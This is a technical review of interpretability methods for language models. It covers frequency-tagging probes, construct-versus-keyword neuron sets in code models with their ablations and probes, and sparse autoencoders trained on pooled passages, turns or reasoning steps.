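The *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* looks for regular patterns in a neuron's activity instead of describing the neuron in words. Its evidence comes from Chinese and English, not from code. The main English texts are four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases. The researchers average each neuron's activations over the tokens of a word, which removes the effect of how the tokenizer splits it. They then treat the text as if it arrived at four words per second, so phrases recur twice a second (2 Hz) and sentences once (1 Hz). A Fourier transform measures how strongly the neuron's activations repeat at each rate.

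The table shows what this would give for three invented neurons whose activations repeat in every sentence.

| Activations on the four words | Repeats at the sentence rate | Repeats at the phrase rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | no | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes |

The probe therefore separates neurons that follow phrases from neurons that follow sentences. It can't identify neurons that follow individual words, because one value per word isn't enough to detect a rhythm faster than one cycle every two words.

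To rule out chance, the researchers compare each neuron with 1,000 random reorderings of its activations. They also shuffle the words within each sentence to make a control text, and select neurons whose rhythm is much stronger in the original text. In the layers where these neurons are most common, they make up 27% of MLP neurons in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

The names "phrase neuron" and "sentence neuron" can be misleading. The first neuron in the table is active throughout the first phrase of each sentence, but the probe would classify it as a sentence neuron. If every sentence had the form "old dogs chase cats", the second could be classified as a phrase neuron just because it responds to nouns. Shuffling the words wouldn't reveal this, because it disrupts the regular positions of the nouns along with the phrases. The third neuron is active only at the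 start of a sentence, yet it also has a peak at the phrase rate.

The same problem would arise in code. In a list of assignments of equal length, such as `a = 1` and `b = 2`, the symbol `=` recurs as often as the statements do. A neuron that responds only to `=` would therefore appear to track whole statements. A control would have to preserve how regularly each token recurs while changing how the tokens group into statements.

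## Does a neuron respond to a construct or only to its keyword?

An ordinary `for` loop in Python begins with the word `for`, so a neuron that is active whenever a program contains a loop may respond to the loop or only to the word. Researchers can separate these explanations with a keyword control, an input that contains the word without the construct, such as the comment `# for`. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam used controls like this for 24 Python constructs and 34 built-in names, and later applied the same approach to two larger models.

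### From prompts to sets of neurons

The first model, Wilam's network, is OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which is small, with about 0.4 billion parameters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. This left each unit with few connections, which they hoped would give it a simpler role. They also kept only about one in four activations non-zero wherever a layer reads or writes values. As before, the neurons are the 2,048 coordinates of each feed-forward block's output.

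Each prompt combines a construct with a built-in name, such as a `for` loop with `len`, and each combination has 50 versions with different variable names. Some place the code at the top level and others inside a function or method, and some add unrelated code before or after it. The activations then go through four steps:

1. Record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and count the neuron as active if the absolute value exceeds a threshold ε.
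2. For each combination, keep the neurons that are active in at least C% of the 50 prompts.
3. Keep only the neurons that passed step 2 for every built-in name combined with the construct. Call this set A.
4. Run the keyword controls and collect the neurons that are consistently active there. Call this set B.

Suppose the loop prompts with `len` leave neurons 3, 8 and 20 after step 2, and those with `print` leave 3, 20 and 41. If there are no other built-in names, A contains neurons 3 and 20. If B contains neurons 3 and 50, then neuron 20 is construct-only, neuron 3 is shared, and neuron 50 is token-only. For a built-in name, A instead contains the neurons that remain active across all the constructs combined with that name.

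The paper gives the number of combinations of 43 constructs and 63 built-in names as 43 × 63 = 1,276, but the product is 2,709. The total of 63,800 prompts matches 1,276 combinations of 50 prompts each, so the data include fewer than half of the possible combinations. A construct therefore appears with about 30 built-in names on average, although the description of step 3 implies that it appears with all 63. If some constructs have fewer combinations than others, their neurons have fewer tests to pass, so their sets of neurons will tend to be larger for that reason alone.

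The controls come in five kinds, shown here for `break`:

| Where the keyword appears | Example |
|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` |
| In a comment | `x = 42  # break` |
| In a longer name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| In a string passed to `print` | `print("break time")` |

Wilam generated 50 controls for each keyword and checked that each was valid Python, that its syntax tree lacked the construct, and that the tokenizer's output included the keyword. The other 19 constructs, such as assignments and function calls, have no distinctive keyword to test.

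### How much of a set is construct-only?

The concept fraction is the share of A that is missing from B:

concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

In the toy example, it is ½, because one of the two neurons in A is also in B. Token-only neurons don't affect it.

Wilam reports that the fraction reaches 62.5% for six constructs that form short statements: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. This figure is based on small counts and comes from layer 5 (counting from zero) with ε = 0.5 and C = 80%.

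| Group | Construct-only | Shared | Total in A | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six short statements | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 other constructs with keywords | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 built-in names | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0% |

The counts are totals over all members of a group, so a neuron that belongs to several sets is presumably counted once for each set. Sixteen entries for six constructs is an average of fewer than three neurons per construct. The shared entries average exactly one per construct in the first row and about one per name in the last row. A single neuron that is active at the end of nearly every prompt would produce almost the same shared counts.

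The averages over all layers are much lower. At the two higher thresholds, C makes almost no difference, so the table combines those settings.

| Group | ε = 0.001, C = 20% | ε = 0.001, C = 50% | ε = 0.001, C = 80% | ε = 0.1, any C | ε = 0.5, any C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 constructs | 1.6% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 9.8–9.9% |
| 34 built-in names | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.5–1.6% | 0.3–0.5% |

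At ε = 0.5, much of the average probably comes from layer 5. In that layer, the fraction for all 24 constructs combined is 42/71, or 59%. If all eight layers count equally, layer 5 contributes about 7.4 of the 9.8 percentage points, and the other seven layers average less than 3%. This estimate is rough because a ratio of totals can differ from an average of ratios.

At the lowest threshold, C = 80%, the signal is spread over more layers. The percentage for the six short statements rises from 0.1% in layer 1 to 30.4% in layer 5, then falls to 17.6% in the last layer. The percentage for the other 18 constructs never exceeds 9.7%.

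Wilam takes the fact that A is never empty, for any construct at any setting, as evidence that the model has dedicated neurons for every construct, because random sets of the same density would have almost nothing in common. If each set contained a random quarter of the 2,048 neurons, five sets would indeed share only two neurons on average, and ten would share practically none. But a neuron that is active in all code would be in every set without representing any particular construct. The stronger evidence is that some neurons in A are missing from B.

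### Are the two sets equally strict?

*CSP-Atlas* describes a much stricter test for including a neuron in A than in B. A neuron enters A only if it passes the consistency filter for every combination, on average about 30 times, with 50 new prompts each time. For B, the paper describes only 50 controls per keyword and no second dimension to intersect over, so a neuron apparently has to pass just once.

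Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with loops and is active in a random 85% of all prompts. With C = 80%, it enters B if it is active in at least 40 of 50 prompts, which has a probability of about 0.88. Its chance of entering A is only 0.88³⁰ ≈ 2%. Most neurons like this therefore end up in the token-only group, even though they have no connection to the keyword either.

Making the two procedures identical would remove the imbalance but not solve the problem, because it would raise the concept fraction among these irrelevant neurons. Of those that enter A, 12% miss B by chance and count as construct-only. If B also required 30 passes, 98% would miss it.

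The neurons that remain in A are probably active in nearly all prompts, in which case they would be absent from B less than 12% of the time. The exact rate is unknown, and it matters because the reported averages are only 2% to 10%. A simple check would be to compare each construct's set A with another construct's set B, such as the loop's A with the B for `import`. If the fraction of A absent from B stayed about the same, it would have little to do with the word `for`.

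Step 3 also treats constructs and built-in names differently. For a construct, it varies the built-in name and keeps the syntax, but for a built-in name it varies the syntax, which probably changes much more of the program. Wilam acknowledges that this removes a name's role in any particular construct by design. The near-zero fractions for built-in names therefore show that few neurons respond to `print` in every construct without also responding to the word in a string or comment, but they don't show that the model represents `print` only as a word.

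Using absolute values can also hide differences in sign. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia found that positive and negative activations have separate meanings in the weight-sparse model. In its example, the strongest positive activations include the keyword `for`, and the strongest negative ones include the built-in function `sorted`. A neuron that was positive after a loop and negative after the keyword in a string would distinguish the two perfectly, but the method would class it as shared.

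### Two larger models and a second language

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) extended the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and to a second language, Rust. Unlike the first model, both new models are dense, meaning few of their weights or activations are exactly zero. The study covers 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs and names that have keyword controls.

The results therefore depended heavily on the threshold, ε. With ε = 0.001, almost every neuron counted as active in every prompt. With ε = 0.1, there were hardly any construct-only neurons. Differences between constructs appeared only at 0.5, the value used for all the main results. Wilam doesn't report any threshold above 0.5, so it's unclear how much the results would change at higher values.

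The consistency filter removed no neurons, because every neuron that exceeded 0.5 in one version of a prompt did so in all versions. Wilam interprets this as a sign that the neurons are stable detectors. Such consistency is surprising, since activations are continuous and the prompts had different names, positions and surrounding code, so it would be worth checking the result against the raw values.

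The main finding is that mostly the same constructs have high concept fractions in both models. The rank correlation between the models is 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Wilam concludes that the language and the prediction task determine which constructs have dedicated neurons.

For Python, a much simpler kind of agreement could produce a correlation this high. Of the 58 items, 24 are syntactic constructs and 34 are built-in names. If both models ranked every construct above every name but ordered the items within each group at random, the expected correlation would be

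3 × (24/58) × (34/58) ≈ 0.73

The real groups probably overlap, so they would contribute less than this. But the average fractions show a large gap between constructs and names, and little agreement about the two kinds of construct:

| Group | Qwen, Python | DeepSeek, Python | Qwen, Rust | DeepSeek, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statements and their Rust counterparts | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
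| Other constructs with keywords | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-in names (in Rust, "objects") | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

Correlations within each group would show how much the models agree apart from the gap between groups. In Rust, the group averages are closer together, so that gap explains less of the correlation. Both models also processed the same kinds of prompts and controls. If the controls for one keyword differ more from its construct prompts than the controls for another keyword do from theirs, that could raise the first keyword's fraction in both models.

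The fraction peaks later in Qwen than in DeepSeek. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it peaks at layers 6 to 7 for both languages. A result about one model's layers therefore may not apply to the other.

This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek processes syntax earlier. Activations can have different scales in different models and layers, so a threshold of 0.5 isn't directly comparable between them. For the six short Python statements, DeepSeek's sets are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. If its other sets are similar, A contains very few neurons at the layer 6 to 7 peak, and a handful can produce a high fraction. Qwen has the opposite problem in its late layers, where the sets for these statements include almost every neuron. Setting each neuron's threshold relative to its normal variation would make the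 comparison more convincing.

Wilam also compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`. The overlap for each pair is the number of construct-only neurons the two constructs share, divided by the size of the smaller set. It averaged 38.7% in DeepSeek and 19.9% in Qwen. All seven pairs exceeded the 10% cutoff in DeepSeek, and all but function definitions (3.8%) did in Qwen. However, overlap can exceed 10% by chance. If the larger set contains 30% of a layer's neurons, a random smaller set will share about 30% of its members with it. Larger sets in DeepSeek could therefore explain some of the difference between the models.

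The other notable result for Rust concerns nine names from its type and trait system, including `Option`, `Iterator` and `Copy`. In layer 14 of Qwen, their sets had an average Jaccard similarity (intersection over union) of 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine. Clustering these same sets had suggested the group, so comparing it with random groups overstates how surprising the similarity is. The study did not detect the group in DeepSeek.

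### Does removing the neurons affect the construct?

*CSP-Atlas* includes no interventions, so its construct-only neurons could be active without influencing the model's output. In the extension, Wilam set construct-only neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log probability of a target token. If these neurons affect how the model handles the construct, the log probability should fall more in prompts with the construct than in keyword controls, and this difference should be larger than after zeroing the same number of random neurons. The test covers only Qwen and Python.

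The table gives the change on construct prompts relative to the change on controls, at the layer where the effect was largest. A negative number means the removal did more harm on the construct prompts.

| Construct | Neurons removed | Layer | Construct-only neurons | Random neurons | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| `try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
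| `while` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| `assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| Function definition | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `for` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

The effects are small. If these are natural logarithms, −0.054 means the target's probability fell by about 5% relative to the controls. Sets with fewer than about 20 neurons had no measurable effect.

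For `break`, removing random neurons had twice the effect of removing the construct-only ones. Wilam suggests that `break` is a rare token that depends on general context, so removing any large set of neurons in layer 19 harms it. The study doesn't test this explanation. Removing the construct-only neurons had exactly the same effect for `break` as for `assert`, which passes, so the two verdicts differ only because of the random comparison.

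That comparison is unstable. Across the seven constructs, the effects of random sets range from −0.066 to +0.066, and the effects of all the construct-only sets lie within this range. The paper reports one value per construct, without the spread between random sets that we would need to judge whether −0.05 is unusual. Choosing the layer with the largest effect also favours the construct-only neurons if the same wasn't done for the random sets.

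Wilam calls the result a double dissociation, but that normally also requires the opposite result. Here, removing token-only neurons would have to harm the controls more than the construct prompts, and the study doesn't report this. The four passes are some evidence that the method finds neurons that matter for these constructs in Qwen, but they don't establish that it does so for the other 20 Python constructs with keywords, for Rust or for DeepSeek.

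### What the probes add

Wilam also trained linear probes to tell construct prompts from keyword controls, using all of a layer's activations and no threshold. For the 24 Python constructs with keywords, accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% in each of Qwen's 28 layers. Accuracy was above 97% even for constructs with very few construct-only neurons, so the threshold misses information in weaker activations.

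The high accuracy in the earliest layers should be interpreted with caution, because a probe can use any consistent difference between the two kinds of prompt, and they differ in more than whether the construct is present. For example, a control such as `{"break": True}` ends in a brace, while a program with a loop usually ends in the loop's body or in unrelated code. In later work on OpenCoder, Wilam found that probes are near maximum accuracy at every trained checkpoint, which makes them useless for ranking constructs.

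The similarity of two constructs' probe directions only partly predicts how much their sets of neurons overlap. Wilam compared the two measures for all 276 pairs of the 24 constructs, using cosine similarity for the probe directions. The correlation was highest in layer 20, at 0.645, where the similarity of the probe directions accounts for about 42% of the variance in overlap.

The probes and the small ablation effects do not establish how the model uses this information. A probe can detect a difference that the model does not use, and ablating neurons can have little effect because other neurons carry the same information.

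### What the last token can show about a phrase

The extension, like *CSP-Atlas*, reads only the last token of the prompt and pools nothing over the construct. A loop prompt might look like this:

```python
for item in cart_items:
    print(len(item))
total = 0
```

A neuron in the set for `for` was active at the last token of the prompt, such as the final `0`. The result doesn't show whether it was also active at `for`, in the rest of the header or in the body.

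The same applies to the keyword controls. Suppose a neuron is active at every `for`, whether in a loop or a string, and at no other token. We would call it a keyword detector, but it would be missing from both A and B for most prompts, because they don't end in `for`. The token-only group therefore contains neurons that are active at the end of the controls and, for whatever reason, didn't meet the stricter standard for A, whether or not they respond to the keyword where it occurs.

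For `break`, `continue` and `pass`, the problem could even reverse the labels. A prompt for `break` can end in the keyword itself if no unrelated code follows, but only the comment example among the five kinds of control ends in it. A neuron that detects only the token `break` could then be active in most of the construct prompts but in only about a fifth of the controls, so it would count as construct-only with C = 80%. *CSP-Atlas* provides a partial check because it also tests C = 20%, which should let many such neurons into B. At ε = 0.1 and 0.5, the lower C left the average fraction almost unchanged, so these neurons probably don't explain much of the result at those thresholds.

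The position of the last token may also help explain why the six short statements stand out, since the last token is closer to the keyword when a statement is short. Wilam found that these statements' construct-only neurons overlap enough to form one cluster in layer 3, but not in later layers. The proposed explanation is that the model organises constructs by structure and sets apart single statements without a body. But `return` is also a single statement without a body, and Wilam puts it in the other group. The group of six reappears in Qwen and DeepSeek, but those prompts follow the same design, so this doesn't rule out the token-position explanation.

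Later tokens probably carry some information about a construct. Gao and colleagues traced how the weight-sparse model computes the nesting depth of a list. An attention head averages a signal from all the opening brackets so far and writes the result at each token. The last token can therefore hold information about structure that began much earlier. But the signal weakens as the context grows, and the model makes mistakes on long lists. Reading only the outputs of feed-forward blocks, as *CSP-Atlas* does, could also miss the signal because it comes from an attention head.

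In another task, the same model leaves information at an earlier token until it is needed. The model must predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable called `current`, which depends on whether the variable is a set. It first copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`, where the program created the variable. At the final token, an attention head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. If the prompt had ended in an unrelated line, the model would not have needed the type, and a reading at the last token might not have detected it.

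A construct-only neuron may therefore reflect information that the model carries forward after a construct. This interpretation could be tested by ending all construct prompts and controls with the same unrelated line and reading the activations there. Since the last tokens would be identical, any difference in activation would have to come from the earlier code.

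## What changes when features are learned from passages instead of tokens?

A standard sparse autoencoder learns its features from the vectors of single tokens, and any pooling over a phrase happens after training. Some newer methods use longer spans during training, either by averaging the vectors of a whole passage before encoding them or by training the features to be similar at neighbouring tokens. Features learned this way more often describe a topic or style and less often a single word. It's less clear that they would describe a function call or a loop any better.

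### Why single-token training favours wording

An SAE is trained to reconstruct each token's vector as accurately as possible from a limited number of active features. Much of that vector is about the token itself. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that it has to encode the token's position in the text and what comes next. In `total += item.price`, the vector at `item` has to help the model predict the dot, whatever the program is for. A feature for "adding up prices" might reduce the reconstruction error a little at every token of the line, but features for particular words and symbols compete for the same few active slots and can reduce the error more at each token.

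Averaging the token vectors in a passage can strengthen what they share relative to what is specific to each token. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part shared by the whole passage, with a squared length of 1, and a part specific to that token, with a squared length of 4. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when we average n tokens, so their squared length falls to about 4/n while that of the shared part stays at 1.

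| Tokens averaged | Shared part | Token-specific part | Token-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 32 | 1 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 512 | 1 | 0.008 | under 1% |

Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. Averaging works less well on short phrases, as the row for five tokens shows, and on anything that keeps recurring. Parentheses, indentation and line breaks recur throughout a program, so even a long average will contain some trace of them.

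### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a separate set of feature values for every token but divided the features into two groups. The first 20% are "high-level" features, which learn to rebuild the token's vector as well as they can on their own. The other 80% are "low-level" features, which fill in what is missing. An extra loss term makes the high-level features similar at neighbouring tokens:

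−log [ exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ′)) ]

Here z holds a token's high-level feature values, z′ holds those of the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over the previous tokens of all pairs in the training batch, which come mostly from other texts. (The full loss also includes the same term with the two tokens' roles swapped.)

Suppose a batch has two pairs. If a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other pair's neighbour, the term is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the term rises to 0.69. The autoencoder therefore can't do well by giving every token the same high-level features.

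The researchers trained these autoencoders on general text with two general language models, Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. They then trained simple classifiers on the features, using tokens from multiple-choice exam questions. Compared with other sparse autoencoders' features, the Temporal features made it easier to identify a question's subject and to tell which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. The improvement in telling questions apart comes partly from the extra training term, which teaches the features to distinguish one text from another.

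Training on passages seems to have sorted steady and changeable information into separate groups of features, but it did not make the features steadier overall. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply each feature changes from one token to the next, relative to how much the model's own vectors change. In Gemma, the figure was 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. For all features it was 0.13, the same as for a standard SAE. The separation is useful to an analyst who wants only one kind of information.

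The distance between the two tokens in a pair also affects accuracy. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token of Pythia's training text with a random earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for telling questions apart and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. They note that people working on code may care more about local features, such as closing brackets, which would fall in the low-level group under this training.

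Features learned from passages may also be hard to interpret where a code construct ends. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some features stayed active after their own text had ended. They suggest that the model retains earlier context. But a loss term that favours agreement between neighbours could have a similar effect, so if a feature stayed active after the end of a loop, we wouldn't know whether the model or the loss term was responsible.

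### Chunks of 32 to 512 tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on activations averaged over chunks, which are contiguous runs of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The activations came from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a general language model, run on one billion tokens of general text. The chunks came in neighbouring pairs, A and B, from the same document. The model processed each chunk separately, so A did not affect the activations in B.

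Let μ_A and μ_B be the average vectors of the two chunks, and let f(μ) be the autoencoder's output for input μ. The three versions train this output to match different targets. The losses below leave out a scaling constant and a term that revives unused features.

| Version | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | the chunk's own average | ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖² |
| Cross-Chunk | the neighbour's average | ½ (‖f(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖f(μ_B) − μ_A‖²) |
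| Joint-Chunk | both | 0.8 ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖² / b₁ + 0.2 ‖g(μ_A) − μ_B‖² / b₂ |

In Joint-Chunk, g is a second output that uses only the first half of the features. Dividing by b₁ and b₂, the errors from always predicting the average target, puts the two terms on the same scale.

Mean-Chunk can still reduce its loss by encoding any wording or layout that remains after averaging, whereas Cross-Chunk benefits only from information that helps predict the other chunk. That information is often the topic, but it can also be the author, language or layout, which neighbouring passages also share.

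The researchers compared these with two token-level autoencoders trained on the same text: a Temporal one and a standard one called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a whole batch. All five have 65,536 features and keep about 128 active per input. For most tests, they encoded each token with the token-level autoencoders and then averaged the results, so part of any difference may come from the order of those two steps.

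These are the main results:

| Test | Best chunk-level result | Token-level result | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high-level features | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) | judges every feature |
| Finding a passage from the same document | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) | none |
| Detecting backtracking without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (both) | writes and checks the test passages |

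For the first test, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash judged each feature from ten texts that strongly activated it, and was not told which autoencoder the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a topic or function and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. With samples of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap between 34.8% and 17.2%.

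The definition of a surface rule is a problem for code, though, because the judge's instructions list "local syntax" and the spelling of programming terms along with exact words and punctuation. A feature active on every loop header, whatever the variable names, could therefore fail the test, even though a phrase-level analysis of code would look for exactly this kind of feature. So a higher share of high-level features doesn't mean that more features represent constructs.

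In the retrieval test, each query chunk had 749 candidates of equal length, only one of them from the same document. The query and the correct candidate shared at most 10% of the distinct words found across the two. The researchers ranked the candidates by how similar their features were to the query's, and counted a success if the correct one was in the top five. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

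Cross-Chunk's lead on this test is not very surprising, because the test closely resembles its training, which also connects two passages from the same document. The result does show that about 128 active features can retain what the passages have in common. However, limiting shared words doesn't rule out layout or writing style as the link.

The third test is about backtracking, in which someone changes a plan after meeting an obstacle. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote passages that show backtracking. The researchers used some of them to choose one feature from each autoencoder, and for each feature they set a cutoff that at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded. DeepSeek then rewrote 100 other passages, keeping the change of plan but removing cue words such as "wait". A passage counted as detected if the feature exceeded its cutoff anywhere in it.

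The gap between 66% and under 5% probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of features. The rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features, but no similar step targeted words that activated the chunk-level ones. On the original passages, which included the cue words, the Temporal autoencoder had the highest average recall across backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning.

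Wang and colleagues also tested passages that kept the cue words but no longer contained the reasoning. They scored each feature by averaging the share of these passages it correctly ignored and the share of cue-free passages it detected. Across all five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk that gave more weight to the neighbour scored 59.2–64.0%. A feature that was never active would score 50% because it would ignore every passage, so the Joint-Chunk features did modestly better than that baseline and the token-level ones did worse.

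The choice of pooling mattered here too. The researchers kept BatchTopK's trained features the same but pooled their values over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoff. Recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, while the rate of correctly ignoring cue words rose by 24 points.

### Dialogue turns and reasoning steps

The chunk-level study builds on work by Der and colleagues, who averaged Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over each turn in chat transcripts and trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the averages. They then used a language model to judge which list of feature descriptions gave a more complete account of a turn's topic, style and purpose. The model chose the turn-averaged features in 87.9% of comparisons.

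That preference depended on how the researchers ran the judge. In a separate check, the same judge chose turn-averaged features 83.1% of the time, but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer. For a smaller judge, however, supplying the beginning raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%. Turn-averaged features also ranked first, by a small margin, on a measure that compared descriptions numerically without a judge.

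Researchers have also tried using whole prompts as the unit. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) describes a small autoencoder with 256 features, trained on GPT-2 Medium activations averaged over each reasoning prompt.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, avoided averaging altogether. Their encoder is itself a language model, which reads a reasoning step together with everything before it. The vector at the last token then goes through a ReLU to give the step's features, ĥ. A second language model receives the earlier text and ĥ, and learns to write out the step. For a step with tokens t₁ to t_L, the loss is

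−(1/L) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | earlier text, ĥ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) + λ‖ĥ‖₁

Because the second model already has the earlier text, the features need to contain only what is new in the step. For instance, when a sum reuses a number from a previous step, the features can indicate which number to use without storing its value.

The encoder in this design starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, but training adapts it to the new task. Unlike features in the other designs, its features therefore describe what the adapted encoder extracts from a step, which may differ from what the original model represents.

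A classifier could predict a step's length and first word from the features almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the features also have to contain enough to write out the step. The results for correctness are more mixed. On grade-school maths problems, the two versions reached 78.6% and 80.6%, compared with 74.4% for token-level features that a small network had combined over the step. On a harder set of problems, the token-level features did slightly better, with 86.9% against 82.7% and 86.2%.

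### What an average leaves out

Der and colleagues measured how well each autoencoder rebuilds both kinds of vector. The error is a fraction of the vectors' average squared length, so an autoencoder that always outputs zero would score 1.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

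The turn-averaged autoencoder does worse on single tokens than if it output nothing. The token-level autoencoder also does poorly on averages, so it is risky to average token vectors and then apply an ordinary SAE.

Another test shows that turn-averaged features lose detail about specific words. A language model received a list of feature descriptions and had to pick which of ten texts they came from. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level features, ranked by their maximum over the turn, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. The token-level descriptions mentioned such words, which are often enough to identify a text.

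For code, the most serious loss may be the position of an error. One example Der and colleagues selected is the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest token-level features concerned only digits and arithmetic. But a turn-averaged feature has a single value for the whole turn, so it can't show which token is wrong. It might suggest that a function contains a bug without helping a programmer find it.

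It might also miss small bugs, such as the misplaced slash in the study by Melo and colleagues, because an average over a whole function would dilute them.

An analyst can recover some of the lost information about position with simple arithmetic. Before the ReLU or top-k step, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the feature's values, so the analyst can calculate how much each token raised or lowered the feature. Der and colleagues don't test whether the tokens that contribute most are the ones a person would point to, and nothing in the training ensures that they are.

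Their nested autoencoder is a more direct solution. Half of its features learn to rebuild the turn average, and the full set learns to rebuild each token:

Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + α ‖x̂_avg − x_avg‖²

Here x̂ₜ uses all the features and x̂_avg uses only the first half. The table shows that this reduces accuracy only slightly on either kind of vector. However, the descriptions of a turn became less complete, perhaps because only half of the features were available for the whole turn.

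### Units of code

None of these studies shows that pooled training finds features for code constructs. The chunk-level study uses a general model, and code appears mainly as one of four passages illustrating which features become active on which subject. A feature that is active on the programming passage and inactive on the medical one may represent only that the text is code.

The chunks are also too long. The header `for item in cart_items:` has six tokens in our example, so even the shortest chunk would usually contain several statements. Chunk boundaries ignore syntax and can fall in the middle of a call. Because the model processes each chunk separately, it has no access to the loop's header when a chunk starts inside the loop's body, so its input doesn't show what the loop runs over.

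Cross-Chunk seems particularly unsuited to finding constructs. A loop in one chunk does little to predict whether the next chunk has one, while the programming language, indentation and naming style usually stay the same through a file. In the study's general text, an ordinary neural network given only the neighbouring chunk's average could explain about 68% of the variance in a chunk's average, so much of the information in that average is about the chunk's surroundings.

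The step-level study uses passages that are closer to units of code. One of its three training sets, OpenCodeInstruct, consists of programming tasks and solutions. Yang and colleagues split the text into steps at boundaries such as punctuation and line breaks. Splitting at line breaks would make our loop header its own step, but it would also divide a call written over three lines into three steps.

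An automatic method found token patterns that predict when each feature is active, and a language model labelled the patterns. On the code data, documentation and syntax together accounted for more than 45% of the features. The patterns predicted activity fairly well, with an F1 of 76%, but this dropped to 37% when training allowed fewer active features. It's unclear how many of the "syntax" features follow a construct rather than a symbol, since a pattern of tokens could describe either. The tests of correctness used only maths problems.

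There doesn't seem to be any published sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations over syntactic units of code. *ast2vec* (2021) is an autoencoder with a similar-sounding aim, but it turns the syntax trees of beginners' Python programs into vectors and back. It was trained on almost 500,000 student programs. Its vectors summarise the programs and contain no information about how a language model represents them.

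The nested design could be adapted to code by averaging over each call, statement or loop instead of each turn. The token-level half of the loss would preserve the position of details such as a wrong operator. Short units would remain difficult, because an average over a five-token call still contains a lot of information about its individual tokens, including the opening parenthesis that nearly every call has.

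## Do clusters of token activations correspond to real categories of code?

Latent concept analysis groups tokens with similar activation vectors, wherever they occur in the data, whereas pooling and passage-level training combine adjacent tokens. Researchers cluster the vectors, treat each cluster as a candidate "concept", and check what its tokens have in common. Many clusters match syntactic categories, but for code it's unclear how much of the match comes from tokens that are the same word.

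### From English words to code tokens

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the method to about 210,000 words from English news. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, and they stopped at 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and found 87.1% of them meaningful. Some were finer than ordinary grammatical categories, with decimal numbers in percentages separated from those in sums of money.

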